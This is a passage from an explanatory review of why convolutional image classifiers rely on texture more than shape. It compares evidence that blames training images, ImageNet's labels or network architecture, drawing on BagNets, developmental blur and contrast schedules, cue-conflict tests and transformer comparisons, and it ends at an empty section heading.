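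Contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences in brightness, takes more steps. The program splits the image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, using a Fourier transform, and measures the power of each. It then deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold that depends on the age t in months:

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how soon the threshold starts to fall faster. With β at 0.0001, the simulation of a newborn's vision removes every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. By adulthood, C reaches 1 and the simulation removes nothing.

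Lu and colleagues tried different settings on mini-ecoset, a collection of 280,000 photographs in 112 categories, and chose three versions. They chose DVD-S for shape bias, DVD-P for accuracy, and DVD-B as a compromise. The simulated age advances by one month per pass through the data in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P, so DVD-S spends the longest on degraded images. They then trained ResNet-50s with the same settings on the full ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

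| Training | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 32% | 34% |
| DVD-P | 73% | 70% |
| DVD-B | 82% | 83% |
| DVD-S | 94% | 90% |

Adults score about 96% on shape bias. On ecoset, DVD-P reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary network, while DVD-B lost 4.3 points. So a large increase in shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least on ecoset's broader categories. The three versions kept the same order when trained on ImageNet, where DVD-S again came close to the human level of shape bias. DVD-B also raised shape bias substantially in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

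In these experiments, Lu and colleagues changed the standard ImageNet recipe even for the comparison network. They avoided very small crops and gave all their networks some random blur, greyscale and brightness changes. The schedule's effect therefore adds to any effect of these changes, which are a milder version of the alterations that Hermann and colleagues tested.

Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B networks on ecoset with every combination of acuity, colour and contrast sensitivity to find out which mattered most. Acuity alone gave a shape bias of 41%, and acuity with colour gave 44%. Contrast sensitivity alone gave 73%, compared with 85% for all three together. Each figure comes from a single network, but the gap between contrast sensitivity and the rest is probably too large to be due to chance variation in training.

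Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast matters more than blur, which earlier work had emphasised, but the two are hard to separate. Fine patterns in ordinary photographs usually have much less power than coarse ones, so a threshold on power also removes a lot of fine detail. The contrast condition therefore probably includes a kind of blur that preserves the strongest edges. This might explain why it works so well, since an object's outline often has more contrast than the texture inside it.

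Lu and colleagues also shuffled the schedule, so that networks saw the same range of degraded images at random times. From a simulated age of about 20 months onwards, these networks had a lower shape bias, averaged over three runs, than those trained on the chronological schedule. This conflicts with the earlier findings on blur, possibly because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, which gives the network less opportunity to switch to fine texture once the blur has gone.

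### From remedy to cause

These experiments show that changing the appearance of training images can greatly reduce texture bias, but not that ImageNet's lack of variety caused it. Training on photographs restyled as paintings raised shape bias to 81%. This result doesn't mean that networks rely on texture because ImageNet contains too few paintings. Any change to the training images that makes texture a poor guide to the class could have a similar effect, whatever originally caused the bias.

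Noise and blur may also just make texture less useful, without improving a network's use of shape. Kim and colleagues found that networks trained with distorted textures leaned more towards shape on their revised test too, but that preference score is also a ratio, so it can rise simply because a network relies less on texture. Among the networks that Yoshihara and colleagues trained with blur, one trained entirely on blurred images had the highest shape bias, but its accuracy on stylized images fell significantly.

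In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise that ranged from faint to nearly overwhelming, like the noise used to train image generators. Shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, though the network also trained for 300 passes instead of the usual 90. When they added noise to the test images as well, shape bias reached 78%. The extra 21 points can't reflect better learning of shape, because the training was the same. The noise probably hid much of the texture in the test images. Average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches and distorted photographs, fell from 57% to 43%.

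Damage to texture can't explain everything, however. Hermann and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered cue-conflict images, with all the texture still visible, and the networks gave more than three times as many shape answers as before. Lu and colleagues found similar evidence using images with an abstract shape, such as the outline of a teapot, hidden in the arrangement of a scene. A DVD-S network trained on ImageNet identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained on stylized images identified 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the cue-conflict test. The DVD-S network seems to have learned something about overall form from its developmental schedule that the other network did not learn from stylized images.

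The evidence therefore supports the claim that the networks would have relied less on fine texture if it had been less dependable in the training images. It is much less certain that this explains the difference between networks and people. The blur that Jang and Tong derived from everyday eye movements had only a small effect. The large effects required much heavier degradation, which was justified by appeal to peripheral or infant vision.

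People may also favour shape for other reasons. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to classify unfamiliar objects. People kept relying on shape even when another feature predicted the category better. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that human shape bias may come from the structure and limits of the human mind, whereas networks acquire their biases from the statistics of their training images. But the participants had years of visual experience, so an early period of poor vision could still have established their preference for shape.

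A more direct test would train one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs of the same objects with more varied focus, distance and light. If the second network relied less on texture, the narrow range of ImageNet's photographs would be a more convincing cause. None of these studies made that comparison or measured how much ImageNet's photographs vary in sharpness or lighting.

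## The case that ImageNet's images and labels reward texture

Sharp, well-lit photographs make an object's texture visible, but a network gains from texture only if it helps to predict the label. On this view, texture bias is a correct response to ImageNet, because training rewards a network only for giving each photograph its label. If small patches of surface are enough for that, the network gains little from learning how the parts of an object fit together. Geirhos and colleagues ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" The photographs might contain patches that identify the class, and the labels might require distinctions that depend on surface detail.

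### Classifying photographs from small patches

The main evidence that small patches are enough to classify ImageNet images comes from networks that can't use anything larger. Brendel and Bethge built these networks, called BagNets, by modifying ResNet-50 (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019). They replaced many of its 3 by 3 convolutions, which are the main way ResNet-50 widens its receptive field, with 1 by 1 convolutions. As a result, each unit in the last convolutional layer could respond to a square of the image at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

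A BagNet scores each square separately. It computes 2,048 numbers that describe the square, then scores each of the 1,000 classes with a weighted sum of them. The network averages the scores over all the squares and converts the averages into probabilities. The average is the same wherever the squares lie, so a BagNet ignores their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

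Older image classifiers also counted local patterns regardless of their position. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and BagNets did considerably better. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the network's five most probable classes. The table gives the top-5 accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues measured, including those for networks they trained and tested on the photographs restyled as paintings.

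| Network | Largest region used | Share of the image | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for 17-pixel squares and 87.6% for 33-pixel squares. The 17-pixel figure matches AlexNet's, although each square covers less than 1% of the image. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a 2015 result by Gatys and colleagues, who gave a simple classifier only the averaged pair responses that style transfer uses to describe texture. The classifier was almost as accurate as the original network.

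The last column shows that this depends on the photographs. When the images had no useful texture but the labels and architectures stayed the same, BagNet-9 lost 60 points and ResNet-50 lost only 14. ImageNet's ordinary photographs therefore contain a lot of local information about the class, and a network can reach high accuracy without combining it into a larger shape.

However, that local information includes more than texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the squares that counted most towards each class, they often found small object parts. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their lettering. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A beak or a finger has a shape, even if it fits inside a 33-pixel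 square. This probably helps to explain why BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on the stylized photographs.

Shape also seems to predict ImageNet's labels well, which is consistent with the success of BagNets. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized photographs reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on the ordinary ones without any further training, more than BagNet-17. This network had started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, so it may have kept some useful texture features. The dataset can explain why texture works, but explaining why networks prefer it requires a further assumption, such as that texture is easier to learn.

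Using larger regions also improves accuracy. BagNet-33 has a top-5 error rate of 13.6% on photographs, compared with 7.1% for ResNet-50. Training therefore rewards a network for using information beyond small patches, although the network could use the larger regions for something other than an object's outline.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

A BagNet's accuracy shows what is possible with small patches, but an ordinary ResNet-50 might reach its answers differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by hiding parts of images. Suppose A and B are two patches that are too far apart to fit in one square. In a BagNet, their effects on the score for a class simply add up:

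drop in score from hiding A and B = drop from hiding A + drop from hiding B

Brendel and Bethge tested whether networks combine distant parts of an image by replacing patches with their average colour, one at a time and then all together. If a network combines the parts, the effect of replacing them together can differ from the sum of the separate effects, because the effect of hiding a wheel may depend on whether the frame is visible. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

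Another experiment hid the 100 small patches that a BagNet-33 ranked most important, which together cover about 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading class fell to 19% in VGG-16, 29% in ResNet-50 and 39% in ResNet-152. All three networks depended on many of the same patches as the BagNet, but the deeper ones depended on them less.

VGG-16 also correctly classified 79.4% of images that had been scrambled into textures, compared with 90.1% of the originals. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The scrambling program matches the internal responses of a network of the same type, so the test favours VGG-16. The program doesn't work well with ResNets, and it is unclear why.

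VGG-16 therefore seems to work much like a BagNet, and ResNet-50 only partly so. This fits the original cue-conflict results, in which VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias of the four networks. But ResNet-50 was also strongly texture-biased, so being able to combine distant parts of an image doesn't by itself make a network shape-biased.

### Labels that separate similar shapes

ImageNet's labels may also make texture more useful. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network has to use texture to tell the many dog breeds apart, because their shapes are similar. The 120 breeds make up 12% of the classes, and a network that recognises every dog but can't distinguish the breeds would label fewer than 1% of dogs correctly.

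Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, if all are equally likely, takes about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. Knowing that a photograph shows a dog narrows the classes to 120, which supplies only about 3 bits. The other 7 must come from differences between breeds. Some of these are differences in shape, such as how long the muzzle is or how the ears are set, but coat pattern and hair length are visible in almost any crop.

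*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) measured how breed recognition changes when a network relies more on shape. Ge and colleagues used MoCo-v2, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly and other photographs differently. They added a scrambled version of each photograph, made by tiling random patches from it, and penalised the network for representing the two similarly. The scrambled version keeps the texture but destroys the overall shape, so a stronger penalty makes the network rely more on shape. As the penalty increased, shape match on the cue-conflict images rose steadily and texture match fell.

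They trained these networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes and then tested them on its dogs. At a penalty setting of 3, accuracy in naming the breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy in recognising the animal as a dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. One would expect this if breeds differ mainly in texture and dogs differ from other things mainly in shape.

The contrast is not clear-cut. Recognising a dog was so easy for these networks that much poorer features might have been enough. A strong penalty also made it harder for the network to match two copies of the same photograph, so some of the drop in breed recognition may reflect worse features in general.

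A milder penalty, with a setting of 2, raised average accuracy over the 100 classes from 77.9% to 79.4%, but a setting of 3 lowered it to 75.6%. Networks trained on all 1,000 classes showed a similar pattern, with 67.6% accuracy without the penalty, 67.9% at 2 and 60.8% at 3. The larger loss on the full set is consistent with finer distinctions needing more texture, although Ge and colleagues trained each of those networks only once. The gains at the milder setting suggest that the original networks relied on texture somewhat more than was best for accuracy, so texture bias may not be simply the optimal response to ImageNet's labels.

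These networks learned their features without labels, and only the final classifier used labels. The experiment therefore shows that texture helps tell breeds apart, but not that breed labels cause networks to rely on it. Hermann and colleagues proposed testing that causal claim by training without labels, which removes the need to separate the breeds.

The stylized photographs are a more direct objection, because the network trained on them relied mainly on shape even though they kept all 1,000 labels, including the breeds. Fine-grained labels don't force a network to rely on texture when texture is uninformative, though they may make it more useful when it is available. When Geirhos and colleagues tested that network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable class, was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50.

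### Classes with a characteristic texture

Texture is a good cue for some classes, whatever the other labels are. Ge and colleagues made a texture version of every ImageNet photograph. They took two patches from each, usually 96 pixels wide, one from the centre and one from a random place, and used a program to grow them into a full image with the same local patterns. A standard ResNet-50 classified 9.3% of these images correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

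Accuracy varied widely between classes. It was below 2.5% for 343 classes and above 50% for 15, including window screens and rapeseed, which have little shape to recognise. The cue-conflict test includes none of these 15 texture-dominated classes, so it leaves out the classes for which relying on texture is most clearly justified.

The 9.3% figure probably underestimates how much texture reveals about the class. The ResNet-50 had never seen synthetic textures, and each one came from only two patches, which could easily miss the most useful part of the object. BagNets trained on small squares and had access to every part of the photograph, including eyes and beaks. Even so, the gap between the 9.3% and BagNets' accuracy suggests that the success of BagNets owes a good deal to small object parts as well as to repeating surface patterns.

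Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, approached the question from the opposite direction, starting with textures and finding the classes that networks connect with them. They showed a standard ResNet-50 about 363,000 computer-generated images of 56 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "fluffy", and counted which of the 1,000 classes it chose. They then calculated a score for every pairing of a texture with a class:

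association = P(class | texture) × (1 − H of texture) × P(texture | class) × (1 − H of class)

P(class | texture) is the share of images with a given texture that the network assigned to a given class. P(texture | class) is the share of images assigned to that class that had that texture. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is high when the network nearly always gives the same class for a texture and rarely gives that class for other textures.

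Many of the strongest associations are expected, such as grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons. Others seem accidental, such as paisley with aprons. Hoak and colleagues argue that the waffle pattern is a legitimate cue because it distinguishes a waffle from a pancake, whereas an apron need not be paisley. The paisley association probably reflects which aprons happened to appear in ImageNet's photographs, though Hoak and colleagues didn't count the paisley ones.

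The network also assigned a class with over 96% confidence to more than 25,000 of the texture images. Texture alone can therefore produce a confident answer, even in images quite unlike the training photographs.

Hoak and colleagues then tried to measure the effect of texture in real photographs. They assigned each photograph a texture by comparing the network's 1,000 output probabilities for it with the typical pattern for each texture and choosing the closest match. Across eight networks, accuracy was up to 67 percentage points higher on photographs with the most frequent texture in their class than on the rest.

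This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method infers the texture from the network's output. If a network mistakes a dog for a window screen, its output will resemble its output for grids, and the method will probably record a grid texture whether or not the photograph contains one. Wrong answers will therefore tend to come with the "wrong" texture. To check the method, ten graduate students each chose the best of four textures for 200 photographs. Their choices matched the method's 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

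The same problem affects Hoak and colleagues' explanation of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. In a collection of 7,500 , more than 90% had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. Because the collection consists of photographs that networks get wrong, the method would tend to produce this result even if something other than texture had caused the mistakes. The associations from the first step don't have this weakness, since the researchers knew which texture each generated image showed.

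### The same network on other kinds of images

If networks adapt to whatever predicts the label, the same architecture should rely on different cues when trained on different kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues tested this using cue suppression, which removes or weakens one cue, such as texture, and measures how much accuracy falls. They trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, with only random crops and flips as augmentation.

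To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges suppressed texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so Burgert and colleagues rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A value of 1 means that the network did as well as before, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

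The three groups of networks relied on different cues. Those trained on everyday photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling and much less from smoothing or greyscale. Medical networks depended more on colour, except for one trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Satellite networks depended most on texture, but also lost a good deal of accuracy without colour. These differences make sense given what the labels distinguish, since farmland and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, and colour matters when diagnosing skin conditions or examining stained tissue.

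The comparison supports the idea that training data determine which cues a network uses, but it also challenges the claim that ImageNet rewards texture in particular. Burgert and colleagues analysed the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. Relative accuracy averaged 0.62 after smoothing but only 0.24 after they shuffled the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of classes. Most of the outliers were plausible. Corn, guacamole and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape, while bath towels, alligators and Chesapeake Bay retrievers depended unusually heavily on texture.

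These results are compatible with those from BagNets. The pieces of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square placed at random on a shuffled image would cross a cut about 98% of the time, and a 17-pixel square about two thirds of the time. Shuffling would therefore disrupt a BagNet too, even though a BagNet uses no large-scale shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies heavily on small parts such as beaks and eyes, which Brendel and Bethge call local features and Burgert and colleagues call local shape. ImageNet seems to reward local detail most, and texture in the narrow sense is only one kind of local detail.

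The comparison between kinds of images has some weaknesses. The ImageNet network trained for 100 passes with one optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, while the medical and satellite networks trained for 50 and 80 passes with another. Learning rate and weight decay also differed, and Hermann and colleagues found that both can change shape bias. The smoothing filter may also remove more than texture from a satellite image, where a car or a house can be only a few pixels wide. These factors could account for part of the contrast, but they don't obviously explain why the medical networks depend on colour.

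Earlier training also affected what the networks relied on. In the main comparison, all the networks for everyday photographs except the ImageNet one had started from ImageNet weights. When Burgert and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, they became more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, but as a group they still relied more on local shape than the medical and satellite networks did. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less accuracy than those trained from scratch when texture or colour was suppressed, and up to 7% more when shape was suppressed. ImageNet therefore seems to make a network rely less on texture than satellite images do.

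### Changing the labels and nothing else

The images and the labels both differ between these datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. The stylized photographs isolate the effect of the images, since the labels stayed the same. A similar test for labels would be to train one network on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and another on the same photographs with broader labels, such as a single class for all dogs, and compare their shape bias. No one seems to have published this experiment.

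A few studies have changed the labels in this way, but without measuring whether networks rely on shape or texture. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared broad and fine labels on the same photographs. In most of the datasets, networks trained with fine labels were better even at naming the broad class. On two subsets of ImageNet, they needed only 40% of the photographs to beat a network trained on all of them with broad labels. Networks evidently learn something useful about broad categories from fine labels, but the study doesn't show whether that is shape or texture. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) sets up the same comparison mathematically, with identical training samples and only the number of output classes changed.

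*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) tested how well networks trained only on class labels could locate the object in a photograph. If specific labels direct a network to small distinguishing details, broader labels might lead it to use more of the object and so locate it better. Broader labels improved the location score by 4.3 points for aircraft and 4.4 for birds, but made no difference on ImageNet. The paper attributes the lack of improvement on ImageNet to its class hierarchy, in which moving up the same number of levels can lead to a much broader category in one branch than in another. However, better location doesn't necessarily mean more use of shape, because a network could also find an object by the area its texture covers.

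Networks trained on other sets of labels give some indirect evidence that fine distinctions between classes aren't the main cause of texture bias. The ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs from ecoset's everyday categories had a shape bias far below the human level, and so did the AlexNets that Yoshihara and colleagues trained on sixteen everyday classes. A network can therefore be strongly texture-biased without having to tell dog breeds apart. However, these results don't show how much difference the labels made, because the photographs or the training settings also differed from those of standard ImageNet networks.

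## The case that the architecture is responsible

The networks trained on ecoset and on sixteen everyday classes were convolutional, like the standard ImageNet networks. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the strongest claim about this shared design. It argues that texture bias comes from the way convolutional networks process images, and that more data or augmentation can't remove it.

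### Kayyam's argument

The argument starts with local receptive fields. A convolution usually covers 3 by 3 positions at a time, so the first few layers can detect fur but not how a cat's ears relate to its tail. A receptive field is wide enough to include both only after many layers. Kayyam argues that this makes networks favour fine local statistics over long-range structure.

The receptive field also overstates how much a unit depends on distant pixels. Along a single row of pixels, two layers of width 3 give a unit a receptive field of five pixels, and those pixels can reach the unit by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes respectively. After n layers the field is 2n + 1 pixels wide. If all the weights are equal, each pixel's influence follows a roughly bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation, in pixels, of

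√(2n/3)

With 16 layers, the receptive field is 33 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 13. Training changes the weights, and real networks also shrink their feature maps between layers, which widens the receptive fields much faster. Even so, nearby pixels have more influence when training starts.

Pooling merges the responses at several positions into one number, either the largest (max-pooling) or the average, so a pattern counts the same if it moves slightly. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling, which reduces each 7 by 7 map of responses to its average. If one map records ears and another records eyes, neither average depends on whether the ear is above or below the eye. Kayyam argues that pooling therefore discards the spatial relations that define an object's overall shape.

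However, pooling loses only the spatial relations that earlier layers haven't captured. If a unit before the pooling responds specifically to an ear above an eye, its average still reflects that arrangement. ResNet-50 can have such units, since its receptive field is nominally 427 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. The architecture may make shape harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent the network from learning it.

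One objection is that data augmentation can increase shape bias without changing the architecture. Hermann and colleagues used it to raise the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%. Kayyam replies that augmentation changes the network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the network will become texture-biased again when the images change.

Results from Kim and colleagues fit this prediction, although they were collected for another purpose. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of stylized and ordinary photographs, before and after further training on ordinary photographs alone. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 36.6% before the further training and 22.9% after it, close to the 22.2% of a standard ResNet-50.

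After the further training, the network still kept most of its improved ability to recognise shape. Kim and colleagues also showed the networks images containing only an object's contours, and scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all 1,000. The average score was 0.73 for the first network, 0.68 after further training and 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50. But when shape and texture conflicted, the network went back to preferring texture. This could be the effect of the architecture, as Kayyam would expect, or it could be because texture predicts the label well in ordinary photographs.

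Augmentation doesn't change receptive fields or pooling, but it can substantially change the patterns that units detect. In Jang and Tong's experiment, for example, training with strong blur shifted the units' strongest responses from fine stripes to coarse ones. Whether augmentation leaves the mechanism in place therefore also depends on whether the mechanism includes those patterns.

Kayyam disagrees with Burgert and colleagues less than it first appears. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam writes that evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments rather than on how an object's parts relate to one another. Burgert and colleagues also found that ImageNet networks depend heavily on local shape. But they deny that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, and think that modern training, like modern architectures, can reduce the reliance on local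 features.

### What small receptive fields do

The clearest support for the first step comes from BagNet-17, which has 17-pixel receptive fields. Hermann and colleagues trained it to classify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflict. They used the cue-conflict images and Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. On both sets, BagNet-17 learned texture more accurately than shape, as expected, because a small square can show one of the small letters but not the arrangement that forms the large one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, so the difficulty doesn't extend to convolutional networks in general.

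There is also some evidence that shape information is lost on the way to the output. A simple classifier could identify the shape class from a ResNet-50's responses 66.2% of the time just before global pooling, but less often just after it. But shape also became harder to identify in AlexNet's last layers, which combine responses with learned weights instead of pooling them.

Kim and colleagues compared receptive fields across a wider range of networks, all trained with random-resized crops as the only augmentation. The table shows some of their results. The shape score is the one described above, and the texture score is the same measure applied to images made of shuffled patches from inside an object.

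| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| AlexNet | 167 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 26.0% |
| Inception v3 | 1,311 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50.4% |
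| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29.4% |

Kim and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.938 between receptive field size and shape score across all their convolutional networks. Networks with smaller receptive fields had higher texture scores, with a correlation of 0.912. They call the receptive field a plausible partial explanation but note that the correlations don't establish a cause.

The most informative comparison is between BagNets and ResNet-50, because BagNets are modified ResNet-50s. Restricting the receptive field to 17 pixels cuts the shape score from 0.56 to 0.10. Once the field is larger than the image, the relationship between field size and shape score is much less clear. ResNet-34 has a field twice as wide as ResNet-50's but almost the same shape score, and the networks with the widest fields are also deeper or more accurate than most of the others. Very small receptive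 fields prevent a network from using overall shape, but they can't explain ResNet-50's preference for texture, since its field is larger than the image.

Inception v3 is the exception in the last column, with shape and texture almost balanced. That score is somewhat uncertain, since Hermann and colleagues measured only 23.1% for the related Inception-ResNet v2 with random crops.

### Replacing convolution and imitating the brain

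To test whether convolution itself causes the bias, Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that uses local attention. Unlike convolution, attention computes new weights at each position from the content and distance of the neighbouring positions. They also tested three CORnets, which are networks modelled on the primate visual system.

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias |
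|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with convolution | 14.4% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50 with local attention | 12.8% | 50.7% | 20.2% |
| CORnet-Z | 9.2% | 52.2% | 14.9% |
| CORnet-R | 19.6% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| CORnet-S | 13.3% | 51.9% | 20.3% |

The two ResNet-50s were trained with the same settings, so they allow a fair comparison of convolution and attention. Shape bias was 3 points lower with attention, a difference within the range found among ordinary ResNet-50s trained with different code. Convolution's fixed weights are therefore probably not why these classifiers rely on texture.

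But this result is weaker evidence against Kayyam than it seems. The attention covered only 7 by 7 positions at a time, and the network kept the general layout of ResNet-50, including its global pooling. The experiment compared two ways of combining local information, while Kayyam objects to building on local information and then pooling it.

Kayyam's recommendations include networks that build in geometric symmetries and "capsule" networks, which represent how parts fit into wholes. The CORnets bear on the remaining recommendation, recurrent and feedback connections, which pass signals sideways or back to earlier stages and may help to join separate pieces of contour. CORnet-Z, the simplest of the three CORnets, has no recurrent connections. CORnet-R has them, and its shape match was more than double CORnet-Z's. Its shape bias was also higher, partly because it gave fewer texture answers.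 With CORnet-Z's texture match, its shape bias would have been 27.3%.

CORnet-S also has recurrent connections. Of the three CORnets, it best matched brain recordings and behaviour, yet its shape bias was no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Recurrence alone doesn't reliably produce a preference for shape. Hermann and colleagues used publicly available pretrained CORnets, so differences in training may also have contributed to the gaps between the CORnets and the other networks.

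### How much the choice of network matters

Hermann and colleagues conclude that architecture has a small but significant effect, though their comparison of AlexNet and VGG16 suggests that it can be larger. AlexNet's shape bias was 17 points higher than VGG16's with random crops and 21.7 points higher with centre crops. By comparison, switching from random to centre crops changed neither network's shape bias by more than 9.3 points.

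The training recipe can't easily explain this gap. Both networks made 90 passes through the data with the same optimiser, learning rates, batch size and weight decay, although identical settings may still suit one network better than the other. The gap was 25.7 points in the original cue-conflict experiment, 16.1 in the same group's later tests and 15.1 in those of Kim and colleagues, so it isn't an accident of one training run. However, the ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 in the cropping experiment had different optimiser settings and training lengths, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

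VGG16 has a lower shape bias than AlexNet even though it is better at recognising shape. On Kim and colleagues' contour images it scored 0.55 against AlexNet's 0.36, and it also did better on the texture images. But its shape match on the cue-conflict images was only 7.6%, barely above guessing. VGG16 can evidently use contours when there is no competing texture, but when both are present it follows texture more often than AlexNet does. One possible reason is that AlexNet's first layer samples the image coarsely, using 11-pixel filters placed four pixels apart, and so loses some fine texture. Hermann and colleagues didn't test which difference between the two designs matters.

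A 17-point gap is also larger than the effect of any single alteration to the training images that Hermann and colleagues tried with random crops. Combining all their alterations had a much greater effect and took a network past 50%, which none of the architectures they tested reached with ordinary training. Architecture therefore affects the strength of the bias considerably, although changing the training images has done more to reverse it.

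In a larger comparison, however, Hermann and colleagues trained 16 high-performing architectures on ImageNet with the same batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and colour augmentation. The more accurate architectures had higher shape match and higher shape bias, while texture match was not significantly related to accuracy. Better architectures seem to extract more information about shape without becoming less sensitive to texture. AlexNet and VGG16 don't follow this trend, since VGG16 is much more accurate than AlexNet but less shape-biased.

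*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) extended the analysis to many more networks and again found that shape bias rose with accuracy, though with large differences between families of architectures. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the architecture fixed. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones leaned more towards texture on the cue-conflict images, so improving accuracy doesn't automatically increase shape bias. The upward trend seems to come from the designs that researchers have developed to improve accuracy, many of which are convolutional.

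Vision transformers test Kayyam's first step more strongly than local attention does, because they can relate distant patches of an image from the first layer. They usually train with heavier augmentation than convolutional networks, so a useful comparison has to match the training data and augmentation. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applied the same augmentations to a small transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and reported a much lower shape bias for the ResNet-50. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared networks of similar size and accuracy. The transformer was 4.7 points more accurate on stylized photographs when each network used its usual recipe, and after further tests they attributed its lead on unusual images mainly to self-attention rather than training. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trained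 every network with the same 300-pass recipe and again found the transformer more robust than ResNet-50, although robustness isn't the same as shape bias. These results support Kayyam's emphasis on long-range connections, but convolution itself may not be the obstacle. Among transformers trained with mixed augmentation, Kim and colleagues found a higher shape score for CMT-B, which adds convolutions (0.89), than for the plain ViT-B (0.72).

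An untrained network has the architecture but has learned nothing from ImageNet, so testing one helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested a ResNet-50 with random weights on cue-conflict images with altered backgrounds and found a rather strong shape bias. So the architecture doesn't produce texture bias before training. It could still have an inductive bias towards texture, because such a bias affects which solution training reaches and needn't be visible beforehand.

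### Widening the pooling and the convolutions

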